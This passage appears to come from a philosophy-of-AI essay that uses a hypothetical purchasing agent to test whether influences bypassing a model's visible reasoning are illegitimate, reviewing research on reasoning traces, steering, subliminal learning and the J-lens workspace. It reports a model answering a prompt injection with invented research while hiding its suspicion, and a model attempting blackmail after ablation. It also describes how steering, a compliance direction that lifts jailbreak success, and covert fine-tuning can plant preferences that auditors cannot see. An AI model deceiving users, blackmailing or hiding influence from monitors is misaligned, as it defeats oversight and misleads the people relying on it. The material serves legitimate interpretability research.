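Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, make the strongest claim against mediation, that answers are often causally independent of the trace. Their index of influence through the trace, CMI, is essentially the one in *Bypassing the Rationale*. They measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls when they replace the activations at the trace's tokens, and compare this with the fall when they replace activations at random positions elsewhere. The bypass score is again 1 − CMI.

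For example, if the two falls were 3 and 1, both CMI and the bypass score would be 0.5. If replacing the trace's activations did no more damage than replacing random ones, the bypass score would be 1.

The main test covered eight items on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model that isn't trained to write long traces. Four items, including both general questions, had a bypass score of 1. The trace mattered most on a logic problem the model got wrong, where CMI was 0.56.

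These results can't support a general claim that answers don't depend on traces. The sample is small, and the averages hide strong effects in particular layers. One arithmetic item had a mean CMI of only 0.08 but reached the maximum of 1 in some groups of layers. The reference answers were also extremely improbable. Even the most likely one had a log-probability of about −12, or less than one chance in 200,000 if these are natural logarithms. A change in the probability of an answer the model would almost never give is poor evidence of what determines the answers it does give. The paper agrees with *Reasoning Theater* that traces matter less for recall questions than for some multi-step problems, but *Reasoning Theater* is a larger study and much better evidence for this.

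### Reasoning without informative words

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten examples, then asked them to answer arithmetic problems immediately, with no written reasoning. In one condition, filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100 came before each answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them.

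Several models did better with the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication, and from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on problems with five to seven nested operations. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 points on the nested problems. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain on either task, although other fillers helped Qwen3-235B in some settings. Opus 4.6 gained 30 points, but this result is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves.

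The models may benefit partly because they use the filler positions to work on the problem in their activations. In a task that involved counting variables in computer code, probes on Qwen3-235B found information about the answer at those positions. But in one multiplication test, filler still helped that model when the experimenters prevented the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. Some of the benefit must therefore come from another effect, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention. The gains from filler were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

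The results without filler may be more important for the proposal. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 per cent of the nested problems without filler or a reasoning trace. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't control how each provider ran its model, so this result depends on whether the setting that turns reasoning off worked as intended. Even the lower scores are hard to reconcile with the second premise, that a model exercises its capacity to reason only in its chain of thought. A model that gets half of these problems right without writing anything down is doing several steps of arithmetic outside its chain of thought.

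Filler also complicates the transplant method. Suppose the purchasing agent writes the same trace with and without the director's note. While the note is in the prompt, it can alter the activations at every token of the trace, and those activations can affect the order. When an experimenter moves the trace to a prompt without the note, the model recomputes the activations and this effect disappears. The calculation then counts the effect as a direct effect of the note, even though it passed through the trace's token positions. A large direct effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the order was determined before the model began writing.

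### Does the trace do the reasoning?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) describes three views of what produces a language model's multi-step reasoning: the meaning of the visible text, the sequence of internal states, or the amount of computation, whatever its form. On the third view, a model does better after a long trace mainly because it has run more times.

Wang argues that the evidence favours a default working hypothesis that models reason mainly through their internal states. Probes can sometimes read a correct representation from a model whose output is wrong. Internal states can also indicate whether an answer will be correct before the text shows it, and researchers have improved reasoning by steering a few internal features without asking the model to write out its reasoning. Extra computation explains why some meaningless tokens help, but not why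 particular internal states matter so much.

Wang concedes that many of these studies don't hold the amount of computation constant, and the hypothesis has stated limits. Visible text can be the better explanation when the task forces the model to work through explicit steps, or when another program executes what the model writes. In tasks that consist largely of search, the amount of computation may matter most. To show that the text matters more generally, experimenters would have to change the meaning of a step while keeping the computation fixed, and show that the answer changes accordingly. They would also have to show that the model had not already settled on an answer internally. The list experiments meet part of this standard, since a random sentence of the same length would be very unlikely to have removed Einstein from the list, but they are stronger evidence for the influence of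 written instructions than of written arguments.

Levy and colleagues take a middle position. They regard the trace as the state the model needs to continue its computation, rather than as a record of how it reached that state. Similarly, a kitchen can cook from a waiter's note that reads "two soups, one fish", but the note doesn't show that the customer chose the fish because the waiter recommended it, since many different conversations could have produced the same note.

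This position fits the evidence better than a choice between text and activations. *Thought Branches* shows that the written reasoning can move a model towards an answer, and *Reasoning Theater* shows that on easy questions it often isn't needed. Neither result supports the exclusive role that the second premise requires the text to have.

### The trace as an instrument

A cue that the trace never mentions can still affect the decision by shaping the trace. Suppose the director's note makes the purchasing agent dwell on B's quick delivery and skip a second check of A's price. The note's influence then satisfies the mediation reading, and every sentence in the trace may be accurate. But if the firm's rules forbid the agent to consider the director's preference, the decision is as corrupt as if the agent had ignored its own trace.

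The reading also excludes influences that seem harmless. If a choice is easy, a sound test report might settle it before the agent writes anything, and the trace might add nothing. The firm would have no complaint, since the report was a good reason to choose B and the agent acted on it. Whether the report had to pass through the trace would depend on how difficult the agent found the choice, not on whether the laboratory behaved properly in sending the report.

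If a firm wants it to matter more that an influence passes through the agent's written reasoning, it can change how it uses that text. The agent could be required to enter each supplier's price, delivery date and test result into software that calculates the ranking. The note could then affect the ranking only by changing one of those entries. A supervisor can check a delivery date against the supplier's quotation, but she has no comparable way to check whether the agent wrote too many sentences about it.

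## Influence exerted on activations and weights

The purchasing agent can at least consider the test report, the director's note and the false argument, because all three reach it as text. Steering (Case 3) and fine-tuning (Case 5) give it nothing to consider, so they should be the easiest cases for a proposal under which influences are illegitimate if they bypass the model's visible reasoning. But developers also use training to create the capacity to reason, and a rule against every influence on the weights would make that training illegitimate too.

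### Finding a steering vector

Steering adds a scaled vector, α*v*, to the activations *h* at a chosen layer. To find *v*, researchers usually collect texts that show a certain behaviour and texts that don't, run the model on both, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (average of *h* over texts with the behaviour) − (average of *h* over texts without it).

Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of the thousands in a real layer, and they averaged (3, 1) when the model was recommending B and (1, 2) when it wasn't. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would add 1 to the first number and subtract 0.5 from the second. Averaging over many texts removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves what the texts with the behaviour have in common.

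In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) repeatedly adjusted a vector until adding it made warm, companionable replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and multiplied one feature at a time by 100.

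A vector can change behaviour without capturing the concept it is named after. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. They made vectors for 20 values in Qwen3.5-9B and checked whether the similarities between vectors matched the distances on the circle. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, the rank correlation was 0.46 for vectors found by subtracting averages and 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero, for vectors found by the method Kirk and colleagues used. After that training, the correlations were 0.24 and −0.01. Yet the methods that failed this test steered behaviour about as well as those that passed. A vector labelled "durability" might therefore make the purchasing agent choose sturdier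 parts without engaging whatever representation of durability the model otherwise uses.

### What the trace looks like under steering

Kang and colleagues asked two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, yes-or-no questions such as whether one should continue until everything is perfect. The models wrote a short thought before answering. Steering could reverse the answer, and the thought changed to match. In one version, the model wrote that striving for perfection was important for personal growth, and in the other, that perfection might lead to unrealistic expectations and disappointment.

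The researchers then classified each thought and each answer separately and counted how often the two disagreed. For Gemma, the rate was 18 per cent before steering and 20 per cent after. For Llama, it was 15 per cent both times. A supervisor who looked for a mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its order would be very unlikely to notice this kind of steering.

The vector plausibly changed the thought, and the thought changed the answer, which would satisfy the mediation reading. But the consistency between the thought and the answer doesn't prove this, because the altered activations were in the prompt, where they could affect each separately. If the unsteered model read a steered thought that warned against perfectionism, it would probably answer no too. In that case the influence would have passed through the visible reasoning even though nobody had given the model a reason to think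 worse of perfection.

Steering may also leave a model's general opinions looking normal. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) steered six open models along directions for ten values, including equality and courage. The models became more likely to say that a described event involved the value, and to choose an action that fitted it. But steering didn't change their judgements about whether abstract statements concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, or that steering has little effect in that region of the model's representations. A simpler explanation may be that the models were already nearly certain about most of the abstract statements, whereas the researchers had removed the clearest cases from the events and choices. A vector that can change a close choice between two suppliers may have no visible effect on easy questions,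 so a firm couldn't rule out steering by asking its agent what makes a good supplier.

### Steering compared with prompting

Kirk and colleagues studied how an AI system that behaves like a friend affects people. In trials with 3,534 British adults, they used steering to set how warm or cold the system was. They chose steering partly because a participant might otherwise change the model's assigned manner through conversation.

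In a test before the trials, simulated users asked models to change their behaviour mid-conversation, for example to "act more like a tool". At steering strengths of plus or minus 1.5, the steered model's behaviour moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given their manner by a prompt dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The steered model was Llama-3.1-70B and the prompted ones were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the difference might have come from the models themselves. But Llama without steering changed about as much as the prompted models did, which suggests that the steering vector kept the behaviour stable. The trials used strengths of at most 1, where the effect may have been weaker.

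A user's request for a less friendly manner is normally a good reason to be less friendly. The prompted models responded to it, but the steered model barely did. This seems a more serious problem with steering than a sentence missing from the trace. Firmness can be desirable, as when a bank wants its assistant to keep account details private however politely a stranger asks. But in Case 3, the firm should worry if the agent keeps choosing B after learning that B's parts have failed.

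The vector changed the model's manner, as its designers intended, but it also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users regardless of the facts. As the designers raised the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9 to 88.6 per cent.

Prompting doesn't always work by giving reasons either. Kang and colleagues also gave their models roles consisting of a name, gender, job and personality type, such as Molly Lopez, a female energy manager. On average, a role changed Gemma's position on 14.6 of 17 values and Llama's on 7.7, while steering one feature changed about four in each model. The roles were in plain text, but it is hard to see how a name like Molly Lopez gives a model a reason to change its position on perfectionism.

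*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines how values a model acquired in training differ internally from values a prompt tells it to adopt. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found a vector for each value under both conditions, and the two vectors partly overlapped. Removing from the trained-in vector what it shared with the prompted one reduced its average effect on a six-point questionnaire from 1.74 points to 0.47. The equivalent operation on the prompted vector reduced its effect less, from 2.21 to 1.62.

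Prompting added a similar component for all ten values studied, which seems to be a general tendency to comply. When a prompt encouraged Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests, adding this common direction raised the attack success rate on one set of requests from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent. A prompt that asks for a value may therefore also make the model more obedient. This makes it difficult to treat prompting as rational influence and training as irrational, because they share some mechanisms and the part specific to prompting looks more like deference than weighing reasons.

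### A prior and a piece of evidence

In Bayesian terms, a belief depends on a prior, which is how likely something seemed beforehand, and on the evidence received since. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompting and steering change the same belief in these two different ways. Let *c* be a concept, such as a persona the model might adopt, *c*′ its absence, and *x* the prompt. Then

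log [P(*c* | *x*) / P(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] + log [P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | *c*′)].

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. On their account, examples in the prompt add to the evidence, while a steering vector shifts the prior by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt.

If the purchasing agent worked this way, it might begin with odds of one to nine on B, a probability of 10 per cent. A report nine times as likely to appear if B were better would make the odds even, and so would a vector that multiplied the odds by nine. Together they would raise the odds to nine to one, or 90 per cent. Anyone who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it had received the report or the vector.

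Bigelow and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by giving it up to 128 examples of how a persona would answer questions, while varying the strength of a steering vector for that persona. The fitted formula closely predicted the model's behaviour at strengths they had left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. However, the tests used yes-or-no questions about personas, and the "evidence" was example answers rather than arguments.

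The account could also explain the persistence that Kirk and colleagues found. If a vector puts the odds of a warm reply at 400 to 1, a request that divides them by 20 still leaves 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. The request has its full effect on the odds but barely lowers the probability. Similarly, a steered agent might still respond to evidence about suppliers but need far more of it than it should.

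A push of this kind doesn't depend on how good B's parts are. Priors don't depend on later evidence either, and an agent without them couldn't learn much from a test report. The firm may even want the agent to have some priors, such as one in favour of suppliers the firm has used for years. Its objection to the vector therefore has to be that nothing about the suppliers justifies this particular prior.

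### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Fine-tuning usually leaves a record that people can inspect, because somebody has to supply the training examples. In Case 5, an auditor who obtained those examples would see that they favoured B. But this safeguard can also fail.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers unrelated to that trait. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait too. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one with broadly harmful tendencies, also produced harmful output, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

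The effect occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message that any reader could decode. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the paper describes the mechanism as unclear and says the result may not extend to traits more complicated than preferences for animals and trees.

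Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service on which the original experiments found the effect reliably. If this explanation is right, a developer might avoid the problem by training differently, but a firm that buys a finished agent may not know which method its developer used.

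Somebody could perhaps use this effect to give the purchasing agent a preference for B. They would train the agent on numbers from a teacher that already preferred B and was built on the same base model. Neither the training data nor the agent's later traces would have to mention the supplier, so neither the agent nor even the auditor would have anything to assess.

Training isn't persuasion, even when the training data is readable. Training a model to reproduce an essay on the importance of durability makes it more likely to produce the essay's words, whether the argument is good or bad. The model may learn something from the argument's content, but it has no opportunity to reject the argument. Reinforcement learning comes closer to involving the visible reasoning, because the model writes reasoning traces and training makes those that led to rewarded answers more likely. But the model still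 doesn't assess the reward or decide whether to accept the change.

### The objection from training

The main objection to the proposal is that if every influence that bypasses the trace is illegitimate, then all training is illegitimate, including the training that taught the model language, arithmetic and how to write a trace. The rule is meant to protect the model's capacity to reason, but it would have forbidden the training that created that capacity.

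Philosophers who write about free will have a similar problem with upbringing. Most people think that someone whose mind has been reprogrammed from outside lacks free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists, who think free will can't exist in a deterministic universe, argue that living in such a universe is like being manipulated this way. Anyone who disagrees has to say how reprogramming differs from the ordinary causes that form a person's character.

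Alfred Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that autonomy depends on how a person came to have her values. He imagines two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works all the time because she values philosophy above almost everything else, while Beth has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. The two women's present states of mind are alike in the relevant respects, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in living by those values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's existing capacities for controlling her mental life and gave her values she can't practically get rid of.

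A defender of the proposal can reply that one can bypass a capacity only if it already exists. Parents who teach a baby to talk don't bypass its judgement, because it has none yet. The earliest training of a model would be permissible for the same reason, and the proposal would apply only to changes made once the model could reason.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves, based on appropriate evidence, as the source of their actions and as fair targets for praise and blame. This usually happens as they grow up among people who treat them that way. If a surgeon implanted a new decision-making mechanism in a patient overnight, it wouldn't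 be her own. Implanting the belief that it was hers wouldn't help, because the belief wouldn't rest on the right kind of evidence.

This second account fits language models badly. A model may write that it takes responsibility for its decisions, but if training directly produced that sentence, the sentence resembles the belief the surgeon implanted. If no current model owns its mechanism in this sense, we can't use ownership to distinguish good training from bad. Mele's condition is easier to apply because it rules out a certain kind of past without requiring the model to have developed as a child does.

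Both accounts are about whether a manipulated person is autonomous or responsible afterwards. Whether the manipulator acted wrongly is a separate question, though hardly anyone would excuse the dean. The firm, too, has a different concern: it wants to know whether it can rely on the order, not whether the purchasing agent is responsible for it.

### Forming an agent and altering one

The reply based on Mele depends on distinguishing between forming an agent and altering one that already exists. This is easy in Beth's case, since she was an adult with settled interests when the brainwashers arrived. A model's development has no equally clear point at which an agent first exists. Developers train the model to predict text, then to follow instructions, then perhaps to write long traces, and a customer may train it again. The model can already reason to some extent after the first stage, so the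 training that turns it into a reasoning model arguably alters an existing agent.

The defender could draw the line later by requiring a more demanding capacity. In Beth's case, this is the ability to examine and change her values, which is close to the self-reflection for which Ward found no evaluation in language models. But if models lack this ability, neither Case 5 nor any other fine-tuning bypasses it. If they have it, training an existing model to care about durability bypasses it just as much as training one to favour B. Either way, this line doesn't separate the training the firm wants from the training it would object to.

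It is also unclear what fine-tuning alters. After the brainwashing there is only one Beth, and her old values are gone, but someone who fine-tunes a model can keep a copy of the original weights and run both versions side by side. One could say that they changed the agent or made a new one with a similar past. A person who suspects that models have moral status may have to choose between these descriptions before deciding whether anybody was wronged.

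The order of events matters less for the firm than it did for Beth. Somebody gave the agent its preference for B before the firm installed it. If the developer had done this in the last week of the original training, it would count as forming the agent, but the firm would be just as badly served. If the firm itself asked for the training on durability a year after installing the agent, that would be an alteration, but nobody would have been misled. The cases differ in whether the people relying on the agent know about the preference and accept it, and in whether it suits the job.

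A defender could drop training from the proposal and limit it to influences on a particular decision. It would then exclude Case 5, although the firm has as much reason to complain about Case 5 as about Case 3. The boundary between those two cases can also depend on where a vector is stored. Someone who adds the same vector at the same layer for every token the model processes could instead store it among the model's weights as a constant and get the same outputs. Under the restricted proposal, the vector would be illegitimate while it was in a separate file, but the proposal would not cover it after somebody merged the files.

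## Criteria based on internal activations

The proposal's second premise is that a model's capacity to reason lies in its trace. But some models do arithmetic without writing anything, or settle on an answer before they start writing, which suggests that some of this capacity lies elsewhere. A defender could therefore keep the first premise and locate the capacity in the model's activations. An influence would then be legitimate only if it engaged the right part of those activations, and someone would have to identify that part.

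The most developed candidate comes from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper draws on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processes running in parallel, mostly unconsciously. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read, making it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with this function in language models, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

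### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the team looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. One could nudge the activations at one layer slightly in some direction and record how the score of every possible output token changes, at that position and all later ones. The result for a single text would depend heavily on its subject, but an average over many texts shows what the direction generally makes the model more likely to say.

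Let *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> be the activations at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average is

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>

over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Each entry in this matrix gives the rate at which one number in the last layer changes with one number in layer ℓ. A matrix of such rates is called a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To read the activations *h* at layer ℓ, one computes

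lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*)),

where norm is a rescaling step, *W* is the matrix with which the model turns its last layer into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

Each token thus has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Its contents made sense only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. In later layers, the lens mostly showed the token the model was about to write.

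To test whether these contents have any effect, the researchers swapped them. If the activations contain six units of the "spider" vector and one of the "ant" vector, a swap makes it one of "spider" and six of "ant" and changes nothing else. They also used ablation, which removes a vector's contribution.

### Five properties of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that researchers associate with conscious access in people, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

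| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it, while the researchers swap in another | Swapping the J-space part of the concept put the new item among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials; swapping the rest did so in 5% |
| Control | The model copies a sentence while following an instruction to think about something else | "Orange" appeared when the subject was citrus fruits; "nine" and then "seven" appeared when the task was 3² − 2 |
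| Silent reasoning | The researchers swap the unspoken middle step of 50 two-step questions | The matching new answer came top in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Flexible use | They make the same swap, such as China for France, under different questions | The matching new answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | They swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in Spanish |

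In one two-step question, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, although this part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from altering the J-space later in the computation.

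They then ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and the model's summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model still wrote fluently, and its scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

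Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model was less capable.

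On two-step questions, swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Swapping "France" might therefore change the answer "Paris" only because the two vectors are similar, not because the model reasons from one to the other. In Claude, the middle step took effect earlier in the network than the answer did, which is evidence against that explanation. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and considers the J-space a rough approximation of it. This seems a fair reading of both sets of results.

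### Reactions that stay out of the text

In one safety test, an auditing program told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked for recent research on the inner workings of AI. The auditor returned made-up results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its team for such research and released unsafe models. Text planted to manipulate a model is called a prompt injection. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". In its reply, the model ignored the allegations, gave no hint of suspicion, and reported research progress it had invented.

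The lens thus showed something like an assessment of an attempted influence, and nobody could have found that assessment in the reply. It plausibly led the model to ignore the results, although a readout can't prove this. The assessment was correct, but the user still received false information.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they made the model pick its preferred option, state a falsehood or misreport somebody else's preference. The model never defended its own preference. In 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option it had been given, in 11 per cent it stopped,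 and in the remaining case it said it had no preferences.

Anyone who controls the purchasing agent's software could do the same by starting the agent's reply with "I will order from B because". The agent might then write a sensible paragraph in favour of B while its activations contained an objection that a supervisor, who sees only the paragraph, would miss.

### A criterion based on the J-space

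These results suggest a replacement for the trace test. Under the new test, an influence engages the model's reason if its content enters the J-space and removing that content eliminates the influence's effect.

To apply the criterion, an experimenter would measure the influence's effect with and without ablating the relevant J-lens vectors. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses B in 10 per cent of runs without the director's note and 60 per cent with it. With the vectors for "director", "boss" and "prefers" ablated, the figures are 12 and 17 per cent. The effect has fallen from 50 percentage points to 5, so nearly all of it depended on that content. The experimenter has to ablate the vectors in the runs without the note as well, because ablation can change a model's behaviour by itself.

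Nobody has run this test on the purchasing cases, but the experiments suggest what to expect.

| Case | Does the content enter the J-space? | Does the effect disappear without it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound test report | Probably | Yes, if the agent has to reason from the report; perhaps not, if the choice is easy |
| 2. Director's note | Possibly, even though the trace omits it | Possibly |
| 3. Steering | Yes, if the attacker uses a J-lens vector | Yes, for such a vector |
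| 4. False argument | Probably | Probably |
| 5. Fine-tuning | Possibly, as a standing preference | It depends on what the training changed |

The criterion handles Case 2 better than the trace does. If the firm's rules allow the director's preference to count, an agent could consider it silently and still pass. But the false argument in Case 4 probably passes as well, so the criterion can't be sufficient for legitimacy, and Case 3 is a worse problem for it.

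### Writing into the J-space

A J-lens vector is an ordinary direction in the activations, so anyone who can steer the model can add one. In one experiment, researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat the choice. After a happy outcome the lens showed words such as "repeat", and after a sad one words such as "switch". When the researchers swapped the "repeat" and "switch" contents, the model's choice reversed in both cases.

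Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the spider example in similar terms. The later step, which recalled the number of legs, used whichever animal the researchers had inserted. This suggests that the model uses such content regardless of where it came from. An attacker who adds the vector for "durable" whenever the agent reads about B therefore meets both parts of the criterion by construction, because the content is present and removing it removes the effect.

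The defender could add that the content must come from the model's own processing of what it has read. This requirement excludes the attacker, but it is hard to check from the activations alone, because Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. In practice, an investigator would have to find out whether anyone had tampered with the machine, and would then know most of what mattered about Case 3 without the lens.

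### A list of topics

Content can enter the J-space easily. When the model read a list that began with "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. With some wordings, just mentioning a concept was almost as effective as telling the model to concentrate on it. A note telling the purchasing agent to disregard the director's preference might therefore put that preference into the agent's J-space.

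The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", where the reader has to infer the relationship. For the purchasing agent, a readout of "durable", "A" and "B" wouldn't show which supplier makes the better parts. The honest report in Case 1 and the lopsided comparison in Case 4 might produce the same list.

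In some cases the J-space's contents do vary with the facts in a way that looks like assessment. When a user mentioned taking 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens showed "safe" while the model was still reading the message. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, it showed "dangerous" and "WARNING". A similar test for the purchasing agent would be to vary the quality of the laboratory's report and check whether both the J-space and the order change with it. Such a pattern across reports would be evidence of weighing, while the presence of "laboratory" in any one readout would add little.

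A further experiment shows how the criterion could count careful handling as a failure. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe a test they inspired. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was then asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different one.

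The model apparently needed the concept in its J-space to avoid acting on it. The purchasing agent might likewise need to represent the director's preference to set it aside, as the firm's rules may require. If so, removing that representation would make the note more influential. Under the criterion as stated, the note would not count as engaging the agent's reason, even though the agent had used its reason to resist it.

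### What happens outside the J-space

The ablation results raise a different problem, which is that the criterion could misclassify legitimate influences. Without the J-space, the model could still do tasks that required only a simple comparison or recalling a fact. Some choices between suppliers may be this simple, for example when one report says that B's parts last twice as long and nothing else distinguishes the suppliers. The report could then determine the choice without depending on the J-space, and the criterion would classify it with the influences that bypass reason. The mediation reading had the same problem when the model made an easy choice before the trace began.

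The defender might reply that such processing is automatic and so isn't reasoning. That reply is circular if "automatic" means only that the J-space isn't involved. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as a working definition, though they note that it matches human automaticity only partly. Arpaly's account of Huckleberry Finn gives another reason to resist the reply, since in it Huck responds to a good reason that never entered his deliberation.

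Written reasoning can also substitute for the J-space. On school mathematics problems, ablating the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. An agent that writes down each supplier's price may therefore depend less on its J-space, and a cue that works through those written steps could pass the mediation test but fail the J-space test. A defender could accept influence through either the written steps or the J-space, but the easy choice might not use either of them.

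The lens can also miss concepts, because it has one vector per token and many concepts, quite possibly including a supplier's name, have no single token. Swapping number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because it represents them in a way that doesn't match the tokens. This is a problem for studying a purchasing decision, which involves many numbers. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. The director's preference may therefore influence the decision even if it doesn't appear in a readout. Nanda expects both omissions and false positives, and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

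Ablation can mislead too. In the staged blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to the model's good behaviour. But the ablation also cut the share of traces in which the model called the situation a test from 71 to 3 per cent. Nanda points out that the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing such words, and that what a model writes affects what it does next. Ablating "director" could change the purchasing agent's trace in the same way. An experimenter could partly control for this by keeping the written trace fixed and ablating the vectors only while the model chooses.

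### One faculty or several

The first premise treats the target's capacity to reason as if it were a single thing. In their part of the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, ask how unified the J-space is. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream also serves a set of specialised modules, as in the full workspace theory.

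They find strong support for the claim about individual representations and suggestive but inconclusive evidence of a stream. Representations useful for arithmetic and others useful for fiction, for example, might become available by separate mechanisms and have little to do with each other. They offer this only as an illustration, but the criterion assumes that considerations in the J-space are weighed together. Price and the director's preference could both be in the J-space and each affect the order without ever being compared, in which case the agent would not have deliberated about them together.

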